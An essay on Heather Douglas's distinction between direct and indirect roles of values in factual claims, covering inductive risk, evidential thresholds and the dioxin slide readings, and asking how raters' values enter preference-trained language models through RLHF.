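# Direct and Indirect Roles of Values in the Factual Answers of Preference-Trained Language Models

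## What are the direct and indirect roles of values, and what is preference training?

Philosophers of science distinguish two ways a person's values can affect a factual claim. Values here are ethical, political and social commitments, such as a concern for public health or a dislike of regulation. In the indirect role, values help the person decide how much evidence is enough before asserting the claim. In the direct role, values take the place of evidence, and the person accepts the claim because it suits them. Douglas (2000) introduced the two terms in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* to describe the work of laboratory scientists, as part of a dispute about values in science that began in the late 1940s.

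The distinction may also apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models partly on people's choices between competing answers, a process called preference training. If people choose answers that fit their values, a model could learn to make empirical claims for reasons that have little to do with evidence.

### The value-free ideal and Rudner's argument

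The value-free ideal is the view that ethical, political and social values should play no part in judging whether a factual claim is supported. Douglas explains in *Values in Science* that its defenders let values decide which projects scientists take up and which experiments are ethically acceptable. They exclude these values only from inference, when a scientist judges whether the evidence supports a hypothesis. There they allow only "epistemic" values, such as accuracy, consistency, scope and simplicity, which they take to mark a good theory whatever anyone's politics. The ideal got its modern form during the Cold War, largely in reaction to an argument by the philosophers C. West Churchman and Richard Rudner.

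Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that accepting and rejecting hypotheses, which scientists do as scientists, requires value judgements. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so whoever accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on "how serious a mistake would be". Rudner thought the usual arguments for values in science were weak. These were that scientists have predilections and that choosing a research problem involves a value judgement. Defenders of value-free science could reply that a good scientist keeps predilections out of the work, and that the choice of problem comes before the science starts.

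Rudner's two examples come from factory quality control. In the first, the hypothesis is that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some toxic ingredient. If the inspector wrongly accepts it, people die, so we require a high degree of confirmation. In the second, the hypothesis is that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is not defective. A mistake here means some bad buckles, so we require much less confirmation. The inspector may have the same kind of sample and the same statistics in both cases, with only the consequences of error differing. Rudner also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project physicists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had framed the problem that way.

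The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept any hypothesis. They can report how probable it is and leave the decision to whoever has to act on it. Rudner had already argued that reporting a probability of 0.7 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.7, which could also be wrong. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, adds that uncertainty can be hard to quantify in practice. Epidemiologists often rely on death certificates, which sometimes give the wrong cause of death, and for rare diseases nobody knows the error rate well enough to account for it in the final figure.

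Rudner's reply seems right but limited. An error of a few points in a probability usually does less damage than a wrong yes or no, and a reader who hears "70 per cent" can still do some of the weighing. Douglas herself grants that reporting probabilities may reduce the problem without removing it.

### Inductive risk and the two roles

The philosopher Carl Hempel supplied the standard vocabulary in 1965. Inductive risk is the risk of accepting a false claim or failing to accept a true one when evidence is incomplete. Judging whether a rule for accepting hypotheses is good requires deciding how bad each error would be, and that takes values. But Hempel also held, as Douglas recounts, that a value judgement can neither support a hypothesis nor count against it, just as the wrongness of killing is not evidence about whether a drug is toxic.

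Douglas turned this into a distinction between roles. Elliott (2011), in *Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science*, quotes the formulation from her 2009 book, where the direct role belongs to values that serve as "reasons in themselves" for accepting a claim. In the indirect role they weigh the uncertainty that the evidence leaves over, and so help to settle what counts as sufficient. (Elliott doubts that the line is sharp enough to police real scientists with, but the contrast is plain in simple cases.)

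Douglas accepts the direct role of values in some decisions, such as a researcher's refusal to use a method because it would make primates suffer. She objects to the direct role in assessing evidence, because a preference for some result would then count as a reason to believe it. That is wishful thinking, and science would lose the reliance on observation that makes scientists worth consulting.

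Her best-known case concerns rat livers. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they had given rats dioxin, an environmental contaminant, for two years and then examined slides of the females' livers for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the results, so pathologists re-examined the slides. Robert Squire reread them in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency. In 1990 they were read again by a panel of seven pathologists, whom a contractor had assembled at the paper industry's request. The table gives the number of livers with tumours according to each reading, using figures that Douglas reproduces.

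| Daily dose of dioxin (nanograms per kg of body weight) | 1978 reading | 1980 reading | 1990 reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

All the readings used the same slides from one experiment, yet at the middle dose one reading found three times as many diseased livers as another. In every reading, tumours were significantly more common at the two higher doses than in the untreated rats, but the readings differed on how common they were. Even the seven experts of 1990, who had a new classification system meant to make such judgements clearer, could not agree and settled the slides by majority vote.

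A pathologist examining tissue slides to judge how dangerous dioxin is may find that some of them are unclear. Classing harmless tissue as cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous than it is, so industry pays for needless regulation. Missing a cancer makes dioxin look safer than it is, which harms public health. A pathologist who thinks the second error is worse may reasonably class the unclear slides as tumours, while a colleague with other priorities may class them as harmless. Both use values in the indirect role, which they can do only because the slides are unclear. A pathologist who sees a tumour in plainly healthy tissue because they want dioxin banned is using values in the direct role.

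Hiding the dose from the pathologists is a good safeguard against that, and Douglas supports it. It could not work fully here, because the higher doses had left signs of acute poisoning that any pathologist would recognise under the microscope. The reading with the lowest counts was also the one that industry had asked for, and it led to weaker rules in Maine, which invites suspicion. But the classification system had changed in the meantime, and we cannot tell from the counts alone whether anyone's values did more than settle the doubtful slides.

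### The evidential threshold

Hempel regarded rules of acceptance as a special case of decision rules such as maximising expected utility. This lets us express Rudner's point algebraically. Let $p$ be the probability that a claim is true, given the evidence. Let $a$ be the loss from asserting the claim if it is false, and $b$ the loss from withholding it if it is true. For simplicity, assume there is no loss from asserting a true claim or withholding a false one.

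Someone who asserts the claim is wrong with probability $1-p$, so the expected cost of asserting is $(1-p)a$. Someone who withholds it is wrong with probability $p$, so the expected cost of withholding is $pb$. Asserting is the better choice when

$$(1-p)a < pb,$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

The fraction on the right is the evidential threshold, the probability a claim must reach, given the evidence, before it is asserted. If asserting a false claim is four times as bad as withholding a true one, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. If withholding the true claim is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.2, and if the two errors are equally bad, it is 0.5. Only the ratio matters, so the badness of the errors can be measured in any unit. A threshold of 0.99 means that a false assertion is 99 times as bad as a missed truth. Rudner's drug inspector may well need a threshold around that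 level or higher.

Ordinary institutions strike very different balances between false positives and false negatives without distorting their view of the evidence. In an example from Douglas, an emergency room accepts many false alarms when screening for heart attacks because missing a real one is much worse. Criminal courts lean the other way and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

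Values enter this calculation through $a$ and $b$, but not through $p$. Suppose two toxicologists both estimate a 0.7 probability that a chemical is harmful. One has a threshold of 0.8 and keeps quiet, while the other has a threshold of 0.5 and issues a warning. They agree about the data but disagree about what to say. If a further study raises the probability to 0.9, both will issue the warning.

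A person whose values play the direct role puts $p$ at 0.9 when the evidence supports 0.7, because they would welcome the conclusion, or ignores $p$. A further study may then not change what they claim, so Douglas suggests checking whether a scientist's claims change as evidence comes in. She acknowledges that this check can't always distinguish the two roles, because a scientist who cares only about avoiding one kind of error has a threshold close to 0 or 1 and will seem just as unmoved by new evidence.

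In practice, research is a series of decisions, and the output of one becomes the evidence for the next. If a pathologist counts doubtful slides as tumours out of caution, that caution affects the $p$ that a regulator later computes from the tumour counts, probably without the regulator knowing it. The formula separates values from evidence within a single decision, but not across a series of decisions unless each person reports how they handled the doubtful cases.

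### Preference training

A language model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. This alone does not make it good at answering questions. Lambert (2025) illustrates this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been through this first stage, continued with George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had been trained further, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

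Preference training is part of that further training, and it adjusts a language model to produce answers that human or AI raters prefer. Engineers usually call it reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They turned to human judgement because nobody could write down a formula for a good answer. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early use of the method on language models, people picked the best of four responses to a text, and their choices served in place of a formula.

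The process starts with the model producing two answers to the same question and a rater choosing the better one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors through a screening test and had them rank the model's outputs for about 33,000 questions and instructions.

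People cannot rate every answer that a model will produce in training, so the developers next build a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which answer raters would prefer. It gives each answer a single number, the reward. To connect these numbers with the raters' choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) traces into modern RLHF. The chance that answer A beats answer B is the logistic function of the difference in reward:

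$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When the rewards are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. A lead of one point raises it to 73 per cent, and a lead of two points to 88 per cent. To fit the reward model, a computer adjusts it until the formula gives the raters' actual choices the highest possible probability. For instance, if 70 out of 100 raters prefer A to B, the best-fitting lead for A is the natural logarithm of 70/30, about 0.85.

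The formula has no term for truth. A true answer earns more reward than a false one only to the extent that raters preferred true answers or that truth correlated with something else they liked. The formula also treats all raters as if they shared one scale of quality, with some noise in their choices. A rater's preference for A adds the same amount to its reward whether the rater chose it for its accuracy or its politics.

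In the last step, the developers freeze the reward model and train the language model against it. The language model answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The usual objective includes a penalty for differing too much from the model as it was before this step (*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, 2025). The penalty is there because the reward at best approximates what people want. Lambert warns that training too hard against it leads to over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising but the answers stop getting better.

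The strength of the penalty, $\beta$, also determines how much a preference among raters shifts the model's answers. If training reached its mathematical optimum, the odds of the model giving answer A rather than B would be the original odds multiplied by $e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$. For the same 70–30 split, the odds in favour of A would rise by a factor of 7/3 with $\beta$ at 1 and about 4,800 with $\beta$ at 0.1. A moderate majority among raters can therefore, in principle, become a near-certainty in the model. These figures are not predictions, because real training stops short of the optimum and the reward model has to generalise from noisy choices over many questions.

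The procedure has variants. Direct preference optimisation, which *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) summarises, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. Developers can also use a language model instead of a human rater to compare answers, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers under the heading of AI feedback.

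In a September 2026 version of his book, Lambert describes preference training as one of three methods that developers now combine, along with imitation of good example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. He thinks the preference stage mostly shapes style, which raises the question of how much room it leaves for raters' convictions. Early results on accuracy were also encouraging. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, the model it was built from, on a standard test of truthfulness. On tasks where the answer should have used only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

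So raters' preferences can favour true answers, and on those tests they evidently did. But the tests did not focus on questions in which raters had a political or moral stake. Such questions often have no checkable answer that could replace a rater's opinion, and a rater choosing between two answers judges style and content together. Ouyang and colleagues say that their method fits a model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values at large.

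Suppose a user asks whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. One answer is an unqualified yes, the other calls the evidence mixed, and a rater picks the second. The rater may think that a confident falsehood on this subject would do real harm, and judge that the evidence isn't strong enough for an unqualified yes. Or the rater may support a higher minimum wage and prefer the second answer for that reason. The training data will contain the same entry in both cases, so it doesn't show whether raters who pick an answer they find congenial are using their values to decide how much evidence is enough or using them in place of evidence.

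## Is the line between the two roles clear enough to use?

As with raters, readers can seldom tell from a scientist's published conclusion whether the scientist set a demanding standard of evidence or simply liked the result. In 2011, Elliott separated two questions that earlier writers had treated as one: whether the distinction between direct and indirect roles makes sense as an ideal for reasoning, and whether anyone could use it to police science.

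He compares this to a debate in ethics. A consequentialist can hold that the right act is the one with the best results without advising anyone to calculate results before every act. Similarly, the distinction could correctly describe good reasoning and still be of little use for catching bad reasoning.

### Three versions of the distinction

The logical version of the distinction is Hempel's point that values can help set the rule for accepting a claim but are never evidence for it. Strictly speaking, as Elliott notes, nobody can break this principle, although people can mistake values for evidence.

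Another version, which the philosopher Ronald Giere held in 2003, separates belief from acceptance. It allows values to influence which theories a scientist accepts as a basis for action, but not which ones the scientist believes. Elliott finds it interesting but undeveloped. The American pragmatists defined a belief as something a person is prepared to act on, which leaves little difference between the two. "Acceptance" can also mean several things, such as thinking a theory is worth pursuing or finding it a useful simplification. Giere's version is also less strict than Douglas's, since an agency could rely on a theory because it suits a moral ideal, as long as nobody believed the theory for that reason.

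Elliott takes the last version, which concerns consequences, from Douglas's own wording. Values in the indirect role concern what happens if a claim is wrong, while values in the direct role concern what the scientist hopes to bring about by making it. Suppose scientists declare a pesticide safe, regulators allow wide exposure, and cancer rates rise because the scientists were mistaken. The cancers follow directly from the announcement, yet they belong to the indirect role because they result from error. "Direct" must therefore mean something like "intended". But a true claim can have effects nobody intended, and these fit neither category. Elliott suggests that Douglas could repair the definition by counting only the consequences of error as indirect, or by separating effects scientists foresee from effects they also intend.

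He also asks why error should get special treatment. Douglas's answer rests on a duty not to be reckless or negligent. A consequentialist would want scientists to weigh all the effects of a claim, including the good effects of being right, and so would have no use for the distinction.

The threshold formula shows a further problem with counting only error. The loss from withholding a true claim is the benefit that asserting it would have brought, so nobody can count one and ignore the other. For example, if a true warning about a chemical would save a hundred lives, the loss from withholding it is those hundred lives.

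Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, draws the line in a better place by arguing that the two roles involve different values, rather than the same values used in different ways. A reasoner may consider how good it is to believe a claim if it is true, how bad it is to believe it if it is false, and the same for not believing it. A reasoner may not consider whether it would be good for the claim to be true. In Magnus's example, if I have cancer, it is good for me to believe that I do, but bad for me to have it. The danger of missing a real cancer is therefore a legitimate reason for a patient to act on weaker evidence, but how terrible it would be to have cancer is not a legitimate reason to dismiss the diagnosis.

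### Catching misuse

Elliott thinks the logical version could well serve as part of an ideal, and perhaps the consequences version could too, once someone sharpens it. He doubts that any of them would work well for policing scientists. A government toxicologist who hates the chemical industry might choose a statistical model that tends to overstate the harm from toxic substances, either to avoid clearing a dangerous chemical or to cost the industry money. Elliott doubts that even the toxicologist could reliably say which motive was behind the choice. If two members of a team choose the model out of caution and a third out of spite, it is hard to say whether their paper is junk science.

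The line is hard to apply partly because people form beliefs largely by habit. Elliott borrows an example from the philosopher John Heil, in which a child learns to be cautious about evidence against his friends. A scientist who cares about women's welfare may likewise accept a theory that would improve it. She may have treated the benefit as evidence, demanded less evidence, or interpreted each finding slightly in the theory's favour. She may not know which, and she has a motive to deny the first, because most scientists agree that values are not evidence. Outsiders depend on her self-knowledge and honesty, and journals do not ask scientists to report how their values influenced their conclusions.

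An accused scientist can also plausibly say that he accepted the theory only as a basis for action, or that he has a stricter threshold than his critics. Watching him over several years might help, because values in the indirect role should matter less as uncertainty shrinks. But Elliott objects that people often cannot wait that long to settle a live dispute, and that a scientist who never changes his mind can say an error would be so dire that even a small remaining doubt matters.

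Some conduct is too bad for any threshold to excuse. Douglas gives the example of climate sceptics who cited the cooling between the 1940s and 1970s without mentioning that aerosols from power stations plausibly explain it. But Elliott points out that critics don't need a theory about the roles of values to condemn people for ignoring relevant data.

He is right that the excuse of dire consequences is always available, but it becomes harder to defend as evidence accumulates. A scientist who still withholds a claim at a probability of 0.999 must think a false assertion is at least 999 times as bad as a missed truth. Each new supporting study raises this ratio. The scientist should also apply the same ratio to other claims where the errors are equally bad, and the excuse seems weak if he doesn't.

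### Evidence-responsiveness

Douglas replied in *Values in Science* that the distinction is "first and foremost" about the logical role of values, and that consequences come in at a later step. A scientist first uses the evidence, together with standards such as internal consistency, to judge how uncertain a claim is. Only then does the scientist use social and ethical values to weigh the consequences of error and help decide whether that much uncertainty is acceptable. On this account, the consequences do not supply a competing definition of the distinction.

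On whether the distinction can be policed, Douglas grants that people's reasoning is not always transparent, even to themselves. She replies that if policing required us to intuit what went on in someone's head each time, we could not police any ideal of reasoning. We can instead look at patterns of argument, and especially at whether people's claims change when new evidence arrives.

She then concedes that a scientist who does not budge may be using values in place of evidence, but may also hold extreme values about error, such as a strong fear of false positives and no concern about false negatives. Douglas thinks we have grounds to reject the scientist's views either way, because we should not rely on someone who has replaced evidence with values or whose weighing of errors we disagree with. She adds that an ideal is also meant to guide our own reasoning when nobody yet knows where the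 truth lies.

The part of this reply that can be observed is evidence-responsiveness, which is how far a judgement changes when the evidence changes and the topic stays the same. Observing this is better than guessing at motives. But Douglas's "either way" is advice about whom to trust, and it does not settle which role the values played. A reader who shares the scientist's fear of false positives has good reason to rely on the scientist if he merely sets a high threshold for evidence, but no reason to if he ignores evidence.

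Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, gives a different reason for concern. He takes wishful thinking to be a move from how things ought to be to how they are, and he argues that values can produce it even when they only set thresholds. His threshold formula is fuller than the one in the previous section, because it also assigns a value to getting things right. Let $A$ be how much better it is to withhold a false claim than to assert it, and $B$ how much better it is to assert a true claim than to withhold it. The threshold is then

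$$t = \frac{A}{A+B}.$$

If correct choices count as zero, this reduces to the earlier formula. But if $B$ is tiny compared with $A$, the threshold is so close to 1 that no realistic evidence will reach it. The values then determine the answer, even though they are never treated as evidence.

$A$ and $B$ can also be negative. Placebos, for example, can help patients because the patients believe something false. A person who prefers convenient errors to inconvenient truths may have negative values for both $A$ and $B$. The rule then reverses. Asserting the claim is worthwhile only when its probability is below $t$, so the person becomes less willing to assert it as the evidence for it grows.

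Dressel admits that these cases may not be typical, but says that confining values to thresholds does not rule them out. He recommends that scientists normally use social and ethical values only to break ties, when two options promise equal benefits for science. He argues that ties are more common than they sound, because scientists can often say only that a probability lies within a range such as 0.3 to 0.4. Where the ethical stakes are high enough to override a clear scientific preference, he thinks scientists should announce that their choice is an ethical one. Rudner's drug inspector could still refuse to pass a drug that is probably safe, but would have to say that the reason was the harm a mistake could do.

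### Rival proposals and wishful thinking

Other philosophers would replace Douglas's distinction or do without it. Any replacement must rule out wishful thinking, in which someone accepts a claim, or rejects a well-supported one, because of what they would like to be true.

The philosopher Helen Longino argued in 1990 that data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions, and that these assumptions often carry values. Douglas mentions early research on primates, human evolution and the interaction of sperm and egg. The researchers generally gathered evidence with care and did not let values shape their inferences in any obvious way. They still reached sexist conclusions, because they overlooked explanations that did not fit their assumptions. Elliott concedes that the logical version holds only for a fixed set of background assumptions. This matters for evidence-responsiveness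 too, since a researcher could respond to every new observation but interpret it using a value-laden assumption.

Longino's remedy is for scientific communities to have public venues for criticism, shared standards, a presumption that members have equal intellectual authority, and a readiness to change in response to critics. This gives some protection against wishful thinking, but only if the community includes people with different wishes, who will find different faults. Douglas objects that rules for a community do not specify what its members should count as a good argument.

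Daniel Steel and Kyle Powys Whyte proposed a different rule in 2012. When scientists design, interpret or report ethically and practically permissible research, their other values must not conflict with values that promote truth. In theory, this rule passes the test because it excludes any wish that gets in the way of truth and requires no knowledge of motives. But applying it requires knowing what promotes truth. On Steel's account, consistency and fit with the evidence always do, but simplicity, for example, does so only in some contexts. As Douglas notes, those contexts may become clear only in hindsight, so the rule is hard to apply while a dispute is still open.

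Elliott (2013) argues in *Douglas on Values* that Douglas's proposal can be interpreted in two ways, both with weaknesses. Elliott proposes instead that a value may influence a scientist's reasoning to the extent that it advances the goals of scientific activity that have priority in that context. For example, if speed matters more than accuracy, scientists should say so and use the faster test. Daniel Hicks adds that we should ask whether the goals are in the right order. In his view, drug companies that put profit above good science defeat their own purpose, because the ultimate aim of their industry is health.

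Choosing a quick test for stated reasons is not wishful thinking, because everyone knows what kind of test they are getting. The approach has a problem when a particular conclusion would itself serve the goal. It would allow a campaign group that wants a chemical banned to accept that the chemical is dangerous because accepting this would help the campaign. If the group were open about its goal, readers could discount the claim, and Hicks could say that the group had its priorities wrong, but neither response would supply the missing evidence that the chemical is dangerous.

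Janet Kourany and Matthew Brown emphasize having the right values. Kourany wants research to meet sound social standards as well as sound epistemic ones at every stage. Brown, following the philosopher John Dewey, objects to giving evidence automatic priority over values, because evidence can be faulty and some value judgements result from careful inquiry rather than taste. He wants evidence, theory and values to fit together to solve the problem that prompted the research.

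Douglas asks what should happen when the evidence strongly supports a theory that our values condemn. If a theory must satisfy both standards, it seems we should reject it, and that would be wishful thinking. She leaves open whether these approaches can avoid this problem, and she has her own proposal to defend. Brown's point about careful value judgements is fair, because the judgement that a policy is cruel may rest on facts about how much people suffer under it. But those facts can count as evidence themselves, and the judgement of cruelty adds nothing to the probability of any further claim.

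### Keeping values out altogether

Defenders of the value-free ideal have the simplest answer to wishful thinking, which is to keep all social and ethical values out of inference. They then have to explain how scientists should decide when the evidence is sufficient. In *For Values in Science*, Brown, an opponent of the ideal, reviews the defences published since 2013. Several revive Jeffrey's proposal that scientists report uncertainties and leave the decision to others. Martin Carrier, for instance, would have advisers offer several policy packages and state the values behind each. Brown replies that hedging makes advice safer but less informative. An adviser who qualifies every statement until it cannot be wrong gives officials nothing to use, so deciding how much to hedge itself requires a value judgement.

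Tarun Menon and Jacob Stegenga argue that scientists should pursue the ideal even if they can never reach it. They advise scientists to look for points where different values would lead to different conclusions from the same evidence, and to remove those points where they can, for example by strengthening the evidence or reducing bias. They make exceptions where ethical or practical needs forbid this. Brown says that recognising the exceptions takes values, so the proposal is really about how to manage values. His description seems right, but the advice is good and fits well with Douglas's view, since stronger evidence can bring people with different thresholds to the same conclusion.

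Uygun-Tunc and Tunc (2025), in *Does inductive risk make the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, contend that inductive risk shows only that scientific knowledge is fallible, which everyone already accepts. They think science can set non-arbitrary thresholds by its own standards. They also point out that statistical significance helps settle whether patients in an experiment really differed from the control group, but establishing that smoking causes cancer requires many methods and the elimination of other explanations. They argue that social values would make matters worse by allowing wishful thinking and introducing disagreements that no evidence can resolve. This is persuasive for conclusions that scientists have had decades to test. But a doctor or a government adviser often has to say something sooner, and must then decide how much evidence is enough.

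### What an observer can check

An observer can see what someone claims and what evidence they had, and can sometimes learn what probability they would give. This is not enough to apply the versions of the distinction that depend on intentions, or on whether a person believes a claim or merely accepts it. The logical version has a behavioural counterpart, evidence-responsiveness. Elliott's objection that we might have to wait years for the evidence is also much weaker when an experimenter can supply it, since a language model can answer the same question with strong and with weak evidence within minutes.

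But a reasoner who responds to evidence may still be engaging in wishful thinking. Take the two toxicologists from the previous section, with thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5. Suppose the one with the 0.8 threshold dislikes the chemical industry, and so overestimates the odds that any chemical is harmful by a factor of four. When the evidence supports a probability of 0.7, or odds of 7 to 3, she sees odds of 28 to 3, or a probability of about 0.9. She will issue a warning whenever the evidence supports a probability above 0.5, just as her colleague does. Both respond to new studies, and nobody could tell them apart by their warnings.

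If someone asked how probable the harm is, she would say 0.9 and her colleague 0.7, and a third person could compare both figures with the evidence. People can misreport such figures, and often nobody knows the right one. Even so, asking for a probability separately from a verdict lets others detect some wishful thinking that they would miss if they saw only the verdict.

Evidence-responsiveness is therefore the version that can be applied to behaviour. A judgement that does not change when the evidence changes a great deal is not following the evidence, whether because values have replaced it, the threshold is extreme, or the person did not understand the new findings. If the judgement does change, evidence has some influence on it, but the reasoner may still have favoured one conclusion from the start.

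A threshold also doesn't have to reflect the values of the person who applies it. Magnus describes a student who treats a result as significant when its p-value is below 0.05, only because they were taught to run the test that way. The student may not know what tradeoff the convention makes, though the statisticians who understand it do. Some conventions and instruments preserve the choices of people who left the field long ago, so an observer who finds out where a threshold lies may still not know whose values it reflects.

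## Whose reasoning do raters' values enter?

In Douglas's example, a single pathologist has the evidence, weighs the consequences of a mistake and makes the claim. Preference training divides this work among the raters, the developer who instructs them, the reward model and the language model, which answers the user. If the answer leans towards what raters wanted to be true, it is not obvious who has used values in place of evidence.

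Philosophers have not settled whose reasoning raters' values enter. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML*, a survey of ways to tell legitimate from illegitimate values in machine learning, lists Douglas's distinction among the approaches that researchers could still apply to the field. None of the works discussed below applies it to raters. Doing so means extending her view in one of several ways.

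### Reasons, causes and effects

Part of the difficulty is that "value-laden" has several meanings. Ward, in *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, distinguishes four that can apply to a choice. Values may motivate the choice, or they may justify it. Somebody's values may have helped to cause it, whether or not the chooser shares them. Finally, the choice may affect things that people value, such as health.

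Values can relate in four ways to the choice of the rater who preferred the answer that called the evidence on minimum wages mixed. Values motivated her choice if she picked that answer because she wanted a higher minimum wage, or because she worried about confident errors. Values justify it if a confident error would do enough harm to warrant caution, even if she never thought about that. Values helped cause it if she was following instructions written by a manager who feared misinformation. The choice affects things people value if the trained model's answers influence how people vote.

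Nyrup (2022), in *The Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning*, applies these four senses to machine learning but describes motivation by values as conscious. Ward includes unconscious motives, which suits raters better because a rater may sincerely believe that the answer that fits their values was just better written.

Both of Douglas's roles for values concern reasons. This is obvious for the direct role. For the indirect role, Ward holds that the argument from inductive risk makes most sense as a claim that scientists need values to justify certain choices. Raters' influence on a model is causal, and a causal influence need not be anyone's reason. In an example of Ward's, Keira wants to save money, so she gives her son Randall a list of the ten cheapest dogs at the animal shelter, and he picks the cutest. Her frugality shaped his choice, but saving money was not his reason for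 it. Raters might influence a language model roughly as Keira influenced Randall, except that Keira only narrowed his options, while preference training changes how the model selects among its options.

### The rater

The simplest answer is that raters do the reasoning and the model only transmits it. Raters have values, and their evidence is the two answers and whatever they know about the subject. But they are judging answers, and may prefer one because it is clearer or more polite. A rater's values play the direct role when she treats the appeal of a conclusion as a reason to judge an answer more accurate. If a rater is asked only which answer she likes, she makes no mistake by picking the one whose conclusion appeals to her, since she is correctly reporting a preference.

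So it matters what the developer asked for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three jobs a rater might have:

- Extending the developers' judgement to cases they have no time for, by choosing what they would have chosen.
- Supplying independent evidence, either about the facts or about what a community thinks.
- Exercising authority over how the system behaves, as part of a representative sample of the public. The raters' decision then counts because of who they are, whether or not it is correct.

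Coyne does not discuss Douglas, but Douglas's distinction has different implications for each job a rater might do. A rater who extends the developers' judgement should apply their evidential threshold, even if her own is higher. A rater who supplies evidence about facts should not let her wishes affect her ratings, but one who reports community opinion should include the community's wishful thinking. A rater with authority may vote for what she wants, which seems reasonable for deciding how formal a chatbot should be. Such a vote is a bad way to decide whether minimum wages reduce employment, because a legitimate majority can be wrong about that and the procedure itself would give values a direct role.

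Raters often cannot tell which job they have. OpenAI told the InstructGPT raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that this leaves open whether to follow company policy, community standards or their own judgement. The resulting ratings probably mix all three, which may partly explain why raters so often disagree. This ambiguity also means that whether a rating misuses values could depend on how the instructions are read.

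### The developer

Another answer is that the developer is responsible, because it treats ratings as evidence of quality. By training a model on them, it acts on the claim that highly rewarded answers are good. The developer uses values in the indirect role if it demands more agreement among raters on medical questions than on film trivia, and in the direct role if it drops raters or rewrites instructions to get a factual conclusion it likes.

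Negligence seems more likely than either. A developer may treat raters' preferences as a sign of accuracy on a subject where those preferences mostly reflect the raters' convictions. It has then relied on a poor measure of accuracy, though it has not substituted its own values for evidence. Nyrup discusses a similar error in a system that prioritised patients for public health programmes. Its designers used spending on health care as a measure of need, perhaps because the data were plentiful. Black patients tended to have less money to spend than other patients who were equally ill, so the system disadvantaged them. Performance measures that treat the labels in a dataset as correct cannot reveal this kind of bias, and Nyrup argues that detecting it takes independent data. Developers can check some contested answers against expert reviews of the evidence, but on other questions the experts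 disagree too.

Developers also have considerable control over what raters choose. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to "our preferences", and they disfavoured applicants for the rating work who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. Coyne contrasts this with research that Anthropic published in 2022, which mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. A chat channel for discussing hard cases did make those raters somewhat less independent. A company could advertise that it defers to its raters while selecting and correcting them until they agree with it. Coyne calls this responsibility laundering, because blame for the model's answers appears to pass to the raters while the company keeps most of the control.

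The developer is therefore a good candidate for blame, but it is less plausibly the reasoner behind a particular answer, since perhaps nobody at the company ever considered the claim or looked at the ratings that affected it.

### The reward model and the language model

The term "direct role" has hardly any meaning for a reward model. The model predicts raters' choices, and its prediction can be correct even when a rater's choice reflects wishful thinking. Similarly, a pollster can correctly report that most people in a town think the local factory is harmless, even if they are wrong, but it would be a mistake to treat the poll as a safety inspection.

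The language model does produce claims about the world. In *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2022) treat a chatbot's statement that it is raining in London as an "assertive", an utterance that represents how things are. The statement is true if it is raining there and false otherwise. By their definition, an assertive also commits the speaker to a belief, but they prefer a reading of their claims that doesn't attribute mental states to the chatbot, and they take no position on whether an AI system could have a mind. We can therefore call a model's answer false without settling whether the model had a reason for it.

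A functional account, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not argue for, goes further and counts a model as a reasoner to the extent that its claims respond to evidence. We could test this by changing the studies supplied with a question. Values play something like the direct role if the model favours one conclusion whatever the studies found. They play something like the indirect role if the model makes claims once the evidence is strong enough, but requires stronger evidence where errors would do more harm.

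Sterkenburg would probably resist this. *Values in Machine Learning* locates values in the choices of the engineers who design an algorithm, not in the choices of the algorithm itself, "whatever that might mean". This is sensible for the paper's main example, a program that reads handwritten digits. A language model is a less clear case, because its answer can change when a user points out that a study had no control group.

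But even a thermometer responds to evidence. We would call a model a reasoner in any interesting sense only if its claims depended on how good the evidence is, in much the same way whatever the subject. Even then, the account describes a pattern in the model's answers and gives us no grounds to blame the model for them.

### A product without a reasoner

We could also stop looking for a reasoner. Nyrup treats decisions as the main thing that can be value-laden, and calls a product value-laden only in a derived sense, if a different decision along the way would have changed its potential effects on things we value. We could then ask whose priorities shaped a language model without asking what the model believes, as we can with a building code.

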